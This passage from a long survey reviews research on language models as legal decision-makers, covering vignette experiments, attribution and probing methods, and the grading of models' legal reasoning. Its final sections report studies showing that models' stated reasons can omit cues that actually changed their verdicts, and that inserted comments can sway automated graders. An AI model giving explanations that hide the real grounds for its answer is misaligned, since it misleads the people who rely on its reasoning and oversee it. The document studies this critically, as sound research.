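Glöckner's percentages seem to be based on case lengths that vary less than those in the parole data. If case lengths are normally distributed with the reported standard deviations of about five minutes, 32% of favourable cases and 48% of unfavourable ones would fit in the time left before a break, and the favourable share would fall only to about 27%. When Glöckner simulated judges who could not foresee how long a case would take, the share fell by only about 15 points, because of the way Danziger and colleagues had trimmed their data and a correlation between successive rulings. Scheduling may therefore explain much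 of the pattern, but not all of it. Still, the fall from 65% to zero should not be used as a measure of how easily hunger sways a judge, or as an easy standard for a model to beat.

### Law and justice in six vignettes

Vignettes are short invented cases that researchers can vary easily. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) used them in six experiments where a legal rule conflicted with the just result in the particular case. They compared about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

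People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when the prompt told them to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves, but they were still far more rigid than people.

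A user's instruction can therefore determine which kind of fact a model considers in the same case. A court that tells a model to "apply the law" is also telling it to leave out hardship that a human judge would have weighed, even if the court considers the instruction neutral.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Katz and Zamir generally regard consistency as a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks. One is that consistent decisions are easy to mistake for accurate ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares several models' sentences with human judges' average sentence. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were, and the paper takes this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

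Closeness to the judges' average sentence is a weak sign of good sentencing, because almost any consistent sentencer will do well by this measure. Suppose three judges sentence the same offender to 24, 36 and 48 months. Their average is 36 months, and they are on average 8 months away from it. A program that gives everyone convicted of this offence 40 months is only 4 months away, without considering anything else about the offender. The paper acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown.

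### Advice on breaking a contract

Models can be equally consistent and still disagree with each other. John Rizner and Matthew Krzus asked five models whether a client should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity when compensation would leave the other side no worse off. Lawyers call this *efficient breach*. For example, a supplier may have promised a machine to one buyer when another offers $5,000 more. If the first buyer can get a replacement for an extra $2,000, the supplier can pay that sum in damages and still be $3,000 better off.

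Legal theorists disagree about whether the supplier should break the contract. Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the duty to keep a contract means only that a person who breaks it must pay damages. Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking a promise wrongs the other party in a way that money cannot fully repair.

Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* draws on 158,388 decisions. It reports that every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, but the models' advice differed by about 96 percentage points.

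| Model | Advised breach |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% |

They also tested the effect of a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract. Earlier experiments found that people feel freer to break a contract with such a clause. The clause also made the models more willing to break the contract, by 8.9 points on average and by 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude's rate by 24.4 points and lowered Gemini's by 21.0.

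GPT-5 already advised breach every time without the attorney instruction, so adding the instruction could not raise its rate. Its lack of response therefore does not show that it ignores such instructions in general.

The study concerns advice rather than judgments, and it did not give the same questions to human lawyers. Rizner works for Filevine, which makes legal software and published the working paper. Even so, the spread in answers is far too large to be noise, and it limits what "formalist" can mean. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the accident case, where legal doctrine supplied an answer. On the contract question, the law sets the damages for breach but not whether the client should breach and pay them, and the advice depended largely on the model. Rizner and Krzus recommend that lawyers disclose the model and prompts they use and check important advice with more than one system.

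### Should sympathy count?

The judges' response to sympathy in the war crimes experiment may be evidence of their fallibility or of their superior wisdom, according to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

*Heart Versus Head* (2015), which reports experiments on sympathy among judges, points out that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards litigants. That requirement and the duty to treat like cases alike are reasons to think the judges were wrong to treat the two defendants differently. If a model gives both defendants the same answer and the judges do not, the model has done better in this respect.

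The opposing view is that applying rules strictly can produce injustice their drafters did not foresee, and that good judges notice this. William Brennan, a justice of the US Supreme Court, thought that a judge's attention to intuitive and passionate responses was both inevitable and desirable. Posner made a related argument in an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He noted that students, like models, apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also said that models learn from the "official story" of law in judicial opinions and have no access to the motives and institutions behind real decisions.

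Students lack judges' experience in managing trials, assessing witnesses and much else, but this does not show that they were wrong to ignore the defendant's character in this appeal. For that, Posner would need an independent reason to think that the judges' decisions were better.

Much of the dispute comes from using "sympathy" in two senses: liking or disliking a party for reasons the law excludes, and hardship that the law allows a judge to consider. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, researchers who tested the effect of sympathy on trial judges gave sentencing as an example of the second, since judges must take a defendant's background into account.

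Suppose a claimant misses the benefits office's deadline because she was in a coma. If the statute lets the office accept late claims for good cause, the coma is legally relevant and a model should consider it. If the statute allows no exceptions, a model that grants the claim departs from the law, even if the result is humane. Under either statute, it should not matter that she is a popular local teacher. A test that varied only how sympathetic she seemed could not distinguish these cases.

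The defendant's characteristics in the war crimes appeal look more like the teacher's popularity than the coma. None of the judges mentioned them in their written reasons. If the judges had thought these characteristics were a proper ground for the decision, at least some of them would probably have said so, as judges do when they make an exception for illness. The other party can also contest an openly stated exception on appeal. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o lacks a form of wisdom that judges have. Katz and Zamir's results are a more serious concern for courts, because in their cases a rule conflicted with justice and the models failed to weigh one against the other. Even in such cases, whether a judge may depart from the rule depends on the law in question.

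### Few cases, many decisions

Repeating a vignette thousands of times shows precisely how a model responds to that vignette. It does much less to show how the model will respond to other cases. Let *k* be the number of vignettes and *n* the number of decisions on each. Let τ measure how much the true effect varies from one vignette to another, and σ how much it varies from one decision to the next. The uncertainty (standard error) of the average effect is roughly

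√(τ²/*k* + σ²/(*kn*))

More decisions reduce only the second term. With six vignettes, if the effect varies by τ = 20 percentage points between them, the first term alone leaves an uncertainty of about 8 points. The war crimes appeal and the accident case are each a single vignette, and the human judges responded to sympathy in only one of them.

Models also respond to irrelevant facts in some kinds of case. In the Chinese sentencing experiments in the previous section, a defendant's wealth affected most of the models. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than people and more reluctant to convict, but showed some of the same psychological biases. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports bias against White defendants and in cases with several accusations. The models also judged guilt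 more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, a detail that hardly affected people.

One plausible explanation is that a clear legal rule leaves other facts little room to influence the answer. Jurors deciding whom to believe, and judges choosing a sentence within a range, have no such rule. If so, a model could ignore sympathy in the accident case but still be swayed by it in a close one. To test this, researchers would have to vary both sympathy and the strength of the legal arguments, then look for an effect of sympathy when the two sides are evenly matched. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner wants a human, not a language model, to "flip the coin" in a close case, because others can then dispute the choice.

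### Famous experiments as test material

The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these experiments. Spamann and Klöhn published theirs in 2016, long before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Klerman and Spamann were circulating a draft of the accident study by August 2019. Both abstracts describe the characteristics meant to arouse sympathy as legally irrelevant, so a model that recognised the case could identify which details to ignore.

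Seeing the published experiments in training might not produce the observed results. The papers' abstracts report that the judges did not follow the law closely, so a model that imitated the published findings would have decided more like a judge. GPT-4o did not do so even when Posner and Saran prompted it to. A model's answer about whether it remembers an experiment is weak evidence, because models cannot reliably report what was in their training data.

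Researchers could test whether a model recognizes the accident case by keeping its legal structure and changing everything else. They could replace the two states with invented ones, give the courts' rules in the prompt, and have one court apply the law of the place where the car was registered. A model that applies the rules in the prompt should do just as well on the new version, while one that relies on the published case should do worse.

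## Tracing an answer to words and internal signals

A tester can also examine which parts of a single case's text produced the answer. *Attribution* methods give each part of the input a share of the model's output score. A computer can apply them to every sentence in a file, so they can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. Other methods look for legal facts in the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Both approaches give precise figures, but in the legal studies so far, those figures often support weaker conclusions than they appear to.

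### Removing a sentence

The simplest attribution method is *occlusion*. The tester deletes a passage, runs the model again and compares its confidence in the answer. Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 for a complete benefits file and 0.55 without the sentence that contains the filing date. That sentence contributed 0.35 to the probability of "refuse". If deleting it had raised the probability to 0.95, the sentence would have counted against that answer.

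Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, compared occlusion results with passages marked by a lawyer and two law students. Their BERT-generation models read the facts of Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases and predicted whether the court had approved or dismissed the appeal. The three annotators spent five months marking 108 cases in German, French and Italian. They highlighted passages as supporting or opposing the court's decision and treated the rest as neutral. The annotators could read the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning, while the models had only the facts.

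The test used 74 of these cases. The researchers created about 28,000 shortened texts by deleting one to four sentences with the same marking at a time. If the model's confidence fell, they counted the deleted text as supporting its answer. If confidence rose, they counted the text as opposing it. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for four of the models on German cases.

| Training data | Predicting the outcome | Matching "supports" | Matching "opposes" |
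| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German cases | 69.1 | 15.1 | 3.0 |
| German and translated cases | 70.5 | 18.1 | 3.2 |
| Cases in all three languages | 68.7 | 27.0 | 2.6 |
| All three languages and translations | 70.6 | 22.0 | 3.8 |

Adding translations to the three-language model improved its predictions but lowered its agreement with the experts on supporting passages. Santosh and colleagues conclude that improving prediction does not necessarily improve agreement with experts.

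The agreement scores are hard to interpret. Deleting a sentence nearly always changes the model's confidence a little, so neutral passages usually get labelled "supports" or "opposes". In the German texts, the researchers deleted supporting passages 1,243 times, opposing ones 201 times and neutral ones about 11,100 times. A model that reacted in the right direction to every supporting and opposing passage would still score only 31 on supporting passages and 7 on opposing ones if its confidence rose slightly for half the neutral deletions and fell slightly for the other half. Supporting passages are much more common in the French texts, where a model that reacted to everything at random would score about 44 on them. The real models scored between 40 and 49. The low German scores are therefore only weak evidence that the models disagree with the experts, and the higher French scores are not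 evidence that they agree.

Researchers can instead ask experts to judge the passages that a method picks out. Namazov and colleagues had experts grade whether passages extracted from European Court of Human Rights cases supported the outcome and whether they were sufficient for it. The experts disagreed with the extraction methods. Such disagreement could mean that the model relied on the wrong facts, or that the method misidentified what the model relied on.

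Another experiment by Santosh and colleagues avoids this ambiguity. They replaced the lower court's name, about seven words in a text of 350, with the names of other courts. In the three-language model, 4.9% of the replacements in Italian cases changed a predicted approval to a dismissal, and 4.2% changed a predicted dismissal to an approval. Most of the other rates were lower. This is a paired test like those described earlier, and it shows directly that the court's name affected some predictions.

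### Facts that work together

Occlusion can miss a ground that appears twice. If a file contains both the filing date and the words "34 days late", deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged because the other remains. Occlusion can also mislead when two facts matter only together. A filing date can't show whether a filing was late without a deadline, so deleting either fact may remove the whole effect, and adding up the two contributions then counts that effect twice.

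SHAP and LIME, applied earlier to the invented welfare benefit, try to deal with this by deleting many different sets of words. LIME fits a formula that gives each word a fixed weight. SHAP averages each word's effect on the score over the different orders in which the words could be put back. Other methods calculate how strongly the score would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent a word, without deleting any words. In their usual form, these methods report one number per word or fact, so they can miss errors in how a model combines facts, such as the welfare network's incorrect combination of distance and type of patient.

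### Tracing a prediction to earlier cases

Lawyers in common-law countries justify a result by citing earlier cases, and a list of highlighted facts omits that reasoning. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, therefore traced predictions to training cases, the only precedents their models could have learned from. The models, built on BERT and Legal-BERT, predicted from the facts which articles of the European Convention a state had violated.

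To measure how much an old case *z* affects the prediction for a new case *z*′, a researcher could delete *z*, retrain the model and compare the results. With about 8,000 training cases, that would mean retraining it 8,000 times. Valvoda and Cotterell used *influence functions*, which estimate the effect without retraining:

influence(*z*, *z*′) = −∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here ℓ is the model's error on a case, and ∇ℓ describes how that error responds to small changes in the model's settings. *H* describes how the total training error curves around the final settings. The result estimates how the error on *z*′ would change if *z* counted slightly more in training.

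Valvoda and Cotterell compared these scores with two ways of using a precedent. A judge *applies* a precedent by citing a case and reaching the same outcome, and *distinguishes* one by citing it and reaching a different outcome because the cases differ. They also used a much broader group of precedents, made up of cases in which the applicants had claimed violations of the same articles. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

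The overall correlations were between 0.084 and 0.157. The highest correlation for any single type of precedent was 0.180, for applied precedents in the broad group where the court had found a violation. Correlations for distinguished precedents were close to zero or negative. This is unsurprising, because a judge cites a distinguished precedent to explain why the new case is different, whereas training on a case with similar facts and the opposite outcome shifts the model's prediction toward the wrong outcome. The most accurate model (F1 of 0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the least accurate (0.64) had 0.137.

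For precedents that the judge had cited, the highest correlation was only 0.013. But cited precedents were rare, with 2,012 of the relevant type, while the broad group alone contained 643,377 pairs of cases. At that rarity, even a model that ranked every cited precedent first would have a correlation of only about 0.10. The models' use of precedent was still far from the judges', but the low correlation exaggerates the gap. A judge's list of citations is also incomplete, since another judge might have cited different cases for the same result.

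### Every combination of ten phrases

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, developed a method that measures combinations of facts directly. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), describes the same method, which has five steps:

1. Two senior legal experts choose ten informative phrases in a case. A program then creates every version of the text in which each phrase is either present or masked, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. To mask a phrase, it replaces the numbers that represent the words with fixed substitute values.
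2. For each version, the program records the model's score for a judgment such as "assault". The score adds up log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) over the tokens of the judgment, where *p* is a token's probability. For a one-token judgment, a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2.
3. The program fits a formula that reproduces these scores by adding up weights. An *AND interaction* adds its weight only if every phrase in a certain set is present. An *OR interaction* adds its weight if at least one of them is.
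4. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers mark each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden, and the majority decides. Forbidden phrases are sensitive but misleading, such as those describing another person's crime.
5. The program calculates how much of the total effect is reliable. An AND interaction is reliable if it contains a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR interaction counts in proportion to its relevant phrases, so one with two relevant phrases out of three is two-thirds reliable.

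The final measure uses the size of each effect and ignores its sign:

share of reliable effects = Σ |reliable effects| / Σ |all effects|

A simplified example with only AND interactions shows how the program calculates a weight. Suppose the score for "refuse" is 0 when a file contains neither the filing date nor the deadline, 0.2 with only the date, 0.1 with only the deadline, and 1.0 with both. The weight for the combination is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.7, the part of the score that neither fact produces alone. In general, the weight for a set of phrases *S* is

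*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*)

where the sum covers every set *T* contained in *S*, |*S*| is the number of phrases in *S*, and *v*(*T*) is the score when only the phrases in *T* are present. The full method can divide the scores between AND and OR interactions in many ways, so the program looks for the division with the smallest total weight.

### Andy, Bob and the shovel

In the paper's main example, Andy and Bob are both defendants. They argue with Charlie, and Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. SaulLM, a legal model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable settings), correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. These were some of the effects of single phrases on its score for "assault":

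| Phrase | Experts' marking | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "slightly injured" | Relevant | +0.47 |
| "bit" | Relevant | +0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Forbidden | +0.93 |
| "injuring" | Forbidden | +0.19 |
| "death" | Forbidden | −1.04 |

Across all interactions, 41.5% of the effects were reliable. For BAI-Law, a Chinese legal model, the figure was 44.5% on the same case. Chen and colleagues also tested two general models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, and used 100 cases from each of five datasets. They report that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment, even when the judgment was right.

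That conclusion depends heavily on how the models handle masked text. The effect of "death" alone comes from comparing two versions in which the other nine phrases are masked. In both, Andy and Bob have done something unspecified to Charlie, and only one version mentions a death. No court would receive a case description like either version, and the models were not trained on anything similar.

The negative effect of "death" may also be sensible, because a reported death makes homicide a more likely charge and assault a less likely one when the file doesn't say who did what. In another of the paper's cases, where the defendant killed a man with a kitchen knife, the word "died" raised the two legal models' scores for murder or intentional homicide by 1.47 and 2.42. The models seem to have correctly learned that a death separates homicide from assault, but they should use the death only when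 choosing a charge for the person who caused it.

This explanation does not account for the shovel, which raised the score for assault. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model associates weapons with charges without working out who used them. That would be a serious fault, but this comparison also masks Andy's own acts. The three effects of Bob's phrases in the table nearly cancel out, summing to 0.08, but they contribute 2.16 to the unreliable total because the measure adds their absolute values. A more direct test would remove Bob's attack, leave Andy's part of the file intact and check whether the judgment on Andy changes.

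Lawyers could also dispute the markings. In many legal systems, someone who takes part in a joint attack can be responsible for what the other attackers do. Andy and Bob are co-defendants who confronted Charlie together, so Bob's shovel might matter to Andy's liability. Three of the sixteen annotators marked "hit", which describes Bob's act, as relevant to Andy.

### The formula and the score

Chen and colleagues show that their formula reproduces the model's score for every masked version. This is weak evidence because the formula has 2,048 possible weights for 1,024 scores, so it could reproduce any set of scores, including random numbers. Their finding that a few weights are much larger than the rest is stronger evidence. In one case, the 50 largest weights for SaulLM averaged 0.078 and the others 0.005. But the researchers had trained the substitute values for masked words to make the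 interactions as sparse as possible. The proof that a few interactions are enough also assumes that the model works well on masked text.

The share of reliable effects can only be interpreted against a baseline. In Andy's case, four of the ten phrases were relevant, so a model that gave each phrase the same weight and used no combinations would score 40%, barely below SaulLM's 41.5%. In a case about a punch, four of the ten phrases were also relevant, but both legal models scored 77%. Individual cases in the paper range from about 30% to 87%, so "over half" is an average of very different results.

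The share of reliable effects can also fail to show that an answer depends on a legally irrelevant fact. In one case, two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home. SaulLM answered "robbery" when Andy was a judge but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer. His occupation should not matter, yet the share was above 80% in both versions. One reason is that the measure counts any AND interaction as reliable if it includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. It therefore counted a combination of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", whose effect fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the occupation changed. Comparing the two answers revealed this problem without using any of the 1,024 masked versions.

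All four models are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method scores only the tokens of the judgment, so it does not examine what a model does when it writes out pages of reasoning first. The study gives good reason to suspect that these models mix people up and rely on occupations, but it does not establish that over half of a current model's grounds are unreasonable.

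### Legal factors in a network's activations

Attribution relates a model's score to the text it was given. Researchers with access to an open model can also examine the calculations in between. At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict whether the text has some property. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training the probe changes only these weights, not the model.

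In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley looked for all 26 CATO factors, the typical fact patterns in trade secret cases, in three small open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. A language model generated short passages that each expressed a factor, such as a company keeping its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Zhang and Ashley kept 6,992 of these and 901 passages with no factor. Other models checked the labels, and human reviewers agreed with the labels on 217 of the 220 passages they reviewed.

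Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On passages not used for training, the best probe for each factor scored between 0.998 and 1.000 in all three models.

A classifier that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, did almost as well as the probes. The probes may have detected typical wording, such as "access controls", rather than the legal fact it expresses. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest testing probes on harder passages, where the wording stays similar but the legal facts change, for example because someone other than the secret's owner took the security measures. A word counter should do badly on such passages, so if a probe still worked, that would be much better evidence that it detects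 the legal fact.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation often mixes several kinds of information. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few *features* chosen from thousands:

activations ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and *b* is a constant. For any given token, most strengths are zero. The autoencoder learns its features without legal labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one responds to.

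Zhang and Ashley used autoencoders that other teams had released, with between 16,384 and 65,536 features per layer. For each factor, they picked the features that best separated the training passages and tested them on new ones. At the middle layer they examined, the average AUC across the 26 factors was:

| Model | Five random features | Best single feature | Best five features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
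| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

A few features therefore contain most of the information that the probes found, but they do not always separate factors that are legally distinct. In the smallest Qwen model, the same feature was the best single predictor of whether people could take the product apart and of whether the defendant did. The first factor concerns whether the information was secret, while the second concerns how the defendant got it. A model that confused them could misjudge a case, although other features may still distinguish them.

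### Information that the model does not use

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Suppose the model in the benefits office represents both the filing date and the word "reminder", but only "reminder" affects its decision. A tester whose probe reads the date perfectly might wrongly conclude that the model applies the deadline. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that reading a concept from activations establishes only an association, and that claiming the concept controls the output requires evidence from an intervention.

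In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an internal signal while the model is working and observes the answer. For example, the researcher could set the feature for security measures to zero in a trade secret case. If the model then stops favouring the owner of the secret, that signal contributed to its answer. Zhang and Ashley leave such experiments to future work.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, carried out interventions on a larger scale. A *neuron* here is a single number in the network's intermediate calculations. They scored each neuron by

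*A* = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *P* is the probability of the target answer. This estimates how much the probability would fall if the neuron were zero. They then set the top 0.5% of neurons for each benchmark to zero and, for comparison, the same number of random ones. The table shows some of the accuracy figures, in percent.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Top neurons off | Random neurons off |
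| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese law | 68.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, US case law | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Chinese law | 28.5 | 0.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Swiss exams | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

The top neurons clearly matter, but probably not only for law. The tests are multiple-choice, so a model that had lost only its legal knowledge could still guess a fair number right. Accuracy near zero suggests that it could no longer give a usable answer at all. In the two Qwen models, switching off the neurons for one task also ruined performance on nearly all the others, including mathematics and translation. The random comparison is also unstable, since switching off random neurons nearly doubled Gemma's accuracy on Chinese law and cut its accuracy on the Swiss exams by more than four-fifths.

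Identifying the grounds for a model's answer in a particular case would take a much narrower intervention. A researcher could suppress the signal for one legal fact, both in cases where the law makes that fact decisive and in cases where it is legally irrelevant. The answer should change only in the cases where the fact is decisive. The researcher could also suppress an unrelated feature of similar strength in the same cases to measure how much of the change comes from disturbing the network at all.

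Even then, a negative result would be hard to interpret. If suppressing a feature leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not use that fact, or other features may carry the same information. A positive result can mislead when one feature represents two factors, because suppressing it removes both. These experiments also require access to a model's internal calculations, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not give outsiders.

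## What the model's stated reasons can show

Few courts can inspect the internal calculations of the models they use, but anyone can read the reasons a model writes. A lawyer can check against the legal sources whether those reasons are good law, but the text alone is not enough to determine whether they describe what produced the answer.

Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces a reader and *faithful* if it gives the model's actual reasons. In the benefits office, the sentence "The claim arrived after the deadline" was often plausible but never faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that unfaithful explanations are especially worrying in law because they can look principled while hiding bias or arbitrary patterns.

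### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) graded each step of five models' answers to 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure. Each question came with the relevant rules, and an expert had explained the right answer.

One question is about Marla, who has moved to Denver, Colorado, for a two-year course. She may not finish it, but she is thinking of working in Denver either way. A person's domicile is the state where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely. Marla has no definite plan to leave, so her domicile is Colorado and not Montana, the wrong answer that many models gave. Suppose a model writes this invented answer:

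1. A person's domicile is the state where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely.
2. Marla lives in Colorado.
3. Anyone who enrols in a course lasting more than a year intends to remain indefinitely.
4. Marla's domicile is therefore Colorado.

This answer gets full marks if only the outcome is scored. Two of its three premises are right, so its *soundness* is 2/3. Its *correctness* is 0, because that score requires every premise and the conclusion to be right. The false premise doesn't change the answer in this case, but if Marla had already accepted a job in Montana starting after the course, the same steps would still lead to Colorado, and the answer would be wrong.

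Mishra and colleagues call this error a right conclusion from false premises. It was the most common error in the conclusions of the two strongest models, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo.

| Model | Accuracy | Soundness | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.784 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.451 | 0.493 | 0.137 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.417 | 0.607 | 0.217 |
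| Mistral 7B | 0.371 | 0.623 | 0.131 |

GPT-4o got 129 questions right, but only 78 of those answers had no faulty step. These figures come from an automated grader that was also built on GPT-4o. Human evaluators had marked 120 answers from the other four models, and the grader identified 84% to 91% of the steps they judged faulty and accepted 86% to 94% of those they judged sound.

One false alarm reduces an answer's correctness to 0, so at those rates the grader would wrongly fail between 27% and 52% of answers with five sound steps, if false alarms are independent. The human marks also suggest that the grader was too strict. On the 30 questions marked by humans, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was 0.60 and its correctness 0.50, a gap of 10 points, compared with 31 points under the automated grader on the full set. The other three models also had smaller gaps under human marking.

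The grader's labels for the type of error also often differed from the humans' labels. In one answer about Marla, the grader marked a step as a misinterpretation for calling her intent "somewhat ambiguous", although Mishra and colleagues describe her plans as ambiguous.

### Long exam answers

*LEXAM* (2025), the law exam benchmark mentioned earlier, also has 2,841 open questions from the University of Zurich. Each has a model answer and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issues to spot and which rules to apply. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the instructions for the automated graders. The instructions are to reward answers that follow the structure of the professor's model answer and to penalise false or invented citations.

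Three models grade each answer, and the lowest of their scores counts. This reduces the advantage a model would get from grading its own work. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 70.20, and GPT-4o scored 56.93. There is no human baseline, so these scores do not show how the models compare with law students.

The researchers tested whether automated graders could replace one of the human experts. In effect, a grader passed if it agreed with the remaining experts at least as well as the replaced expert did. Only commercial models and very large reasoning models passed consistently on their own, but carefully chosen groups of open models also passed. This is good evidence that the scores resemble expert marks, but weaker evidence that they measure legal quality, because a grader can pass more easily when the experts disagree with each other.

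### Arguing for the losing side

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) gave models the facts, a legal question and the side to argue for, and asked them to write the reasoning section of an American appellate opinion. Lawyers and paralegals scored each output from 0 to 4 on whether its citations were relevant, whether it stated the conditions of the cited rules correctly, and whether its arguments were valid. The table shows average scores for GPT-4o Deep Research, which searches the web before it writes.

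| Task | Citations | Conditions | Arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argue for the side the court favoured | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Argue for the opposite side | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Court's side, most important fact deleted | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Court's side, least important fact deleted | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model has a limited ability to argue the other side. But the winning side may have had the better case. The model could also have found the court's opinion online, with a complete argument for the winner. The last two rows make it more plausible that the model relied on the opinion. For those tasks, the instructions forbade the model to cite the original case or copy the court's method. Deleting the least important fact lowered the scores almost as much as deleting the most important one, so the instructions may explain much of the fall.

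The samples also seem smaller than the paper states. It reports 50 outputs for each of the first two tasks, but it also reports that 17% of the opposite-side outputs scored 0 for citations. With 50 outputs, each would count for 2%, so 17% would be impossible. The published percentages fit 24 outputs for the court's side and 12 for the opposite side. With samples this small, the 0.91 gap in citation scores has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.9. Two of the twelve opposite-side outputs apparently scored 0 for citations, and the other ten averaged 2.9.

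Some of the mistakes would be hard for a non-lawyer to notice. In *Visser v. Auto Alley*, OpenAI's o3 discussed whether a judgment was enforceable, although the parties had agreed to that judgment and the appeals court could not review it. In another case, GPT-4o Deep Research stated a rule of South Dakota law correctly but cited no authority for it. On the first two tasks in the table, the two annotators agreed on 74% to 84% of scores, and they agreed least about whether arguments were valid.

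Han and colleagues also had five models grade the outputs with the same rubric, and the models' agreement with the lawyers varied widely. Claude 3.7's scores for argument validity had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the lawyers' scores on the opposite-side outputs, but 0 on the court's-side outputs. This may be because most court's-side outputs scored 3 or 4, which left little difference to detect, while the opposite-side outputs included complete failures. An automated grader may therefore be able to identify very poor answers but not rank competent ones.

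Comments about a piece of work can also sway the automated grader judging it. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a comment saying that the work contained an error changed verdicts far more than one asking the grader to check for that error. On four of five datasets, saying the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than saying it had succeeded.

### The hidden-cue test

Even a perfect grade for legal reasoning does not show that the reasoning produced the answer. To check this, researchers add a cue to the question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they look at whether the explanation mentions the cue.

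*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applies this test to something close to a legal judgment. The researchers took 100 online posts in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those with the most votes that the poster was in the wrong. They then added a sentence saying that an expert thought the opposite. If a model changes its verdict to match the expert's but cites only the facts of the dispute, its explanation has probably left out one of the reasons for the verdict. As in any paired test, the tester also has to check that the verdict wouldn't have changed on a simple rerun.

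In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran hidden-cue tests on six models acting as judges of texts, not lawsuits. The models chose the better of two forum answers to a factual question, or of two short stories, and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels.

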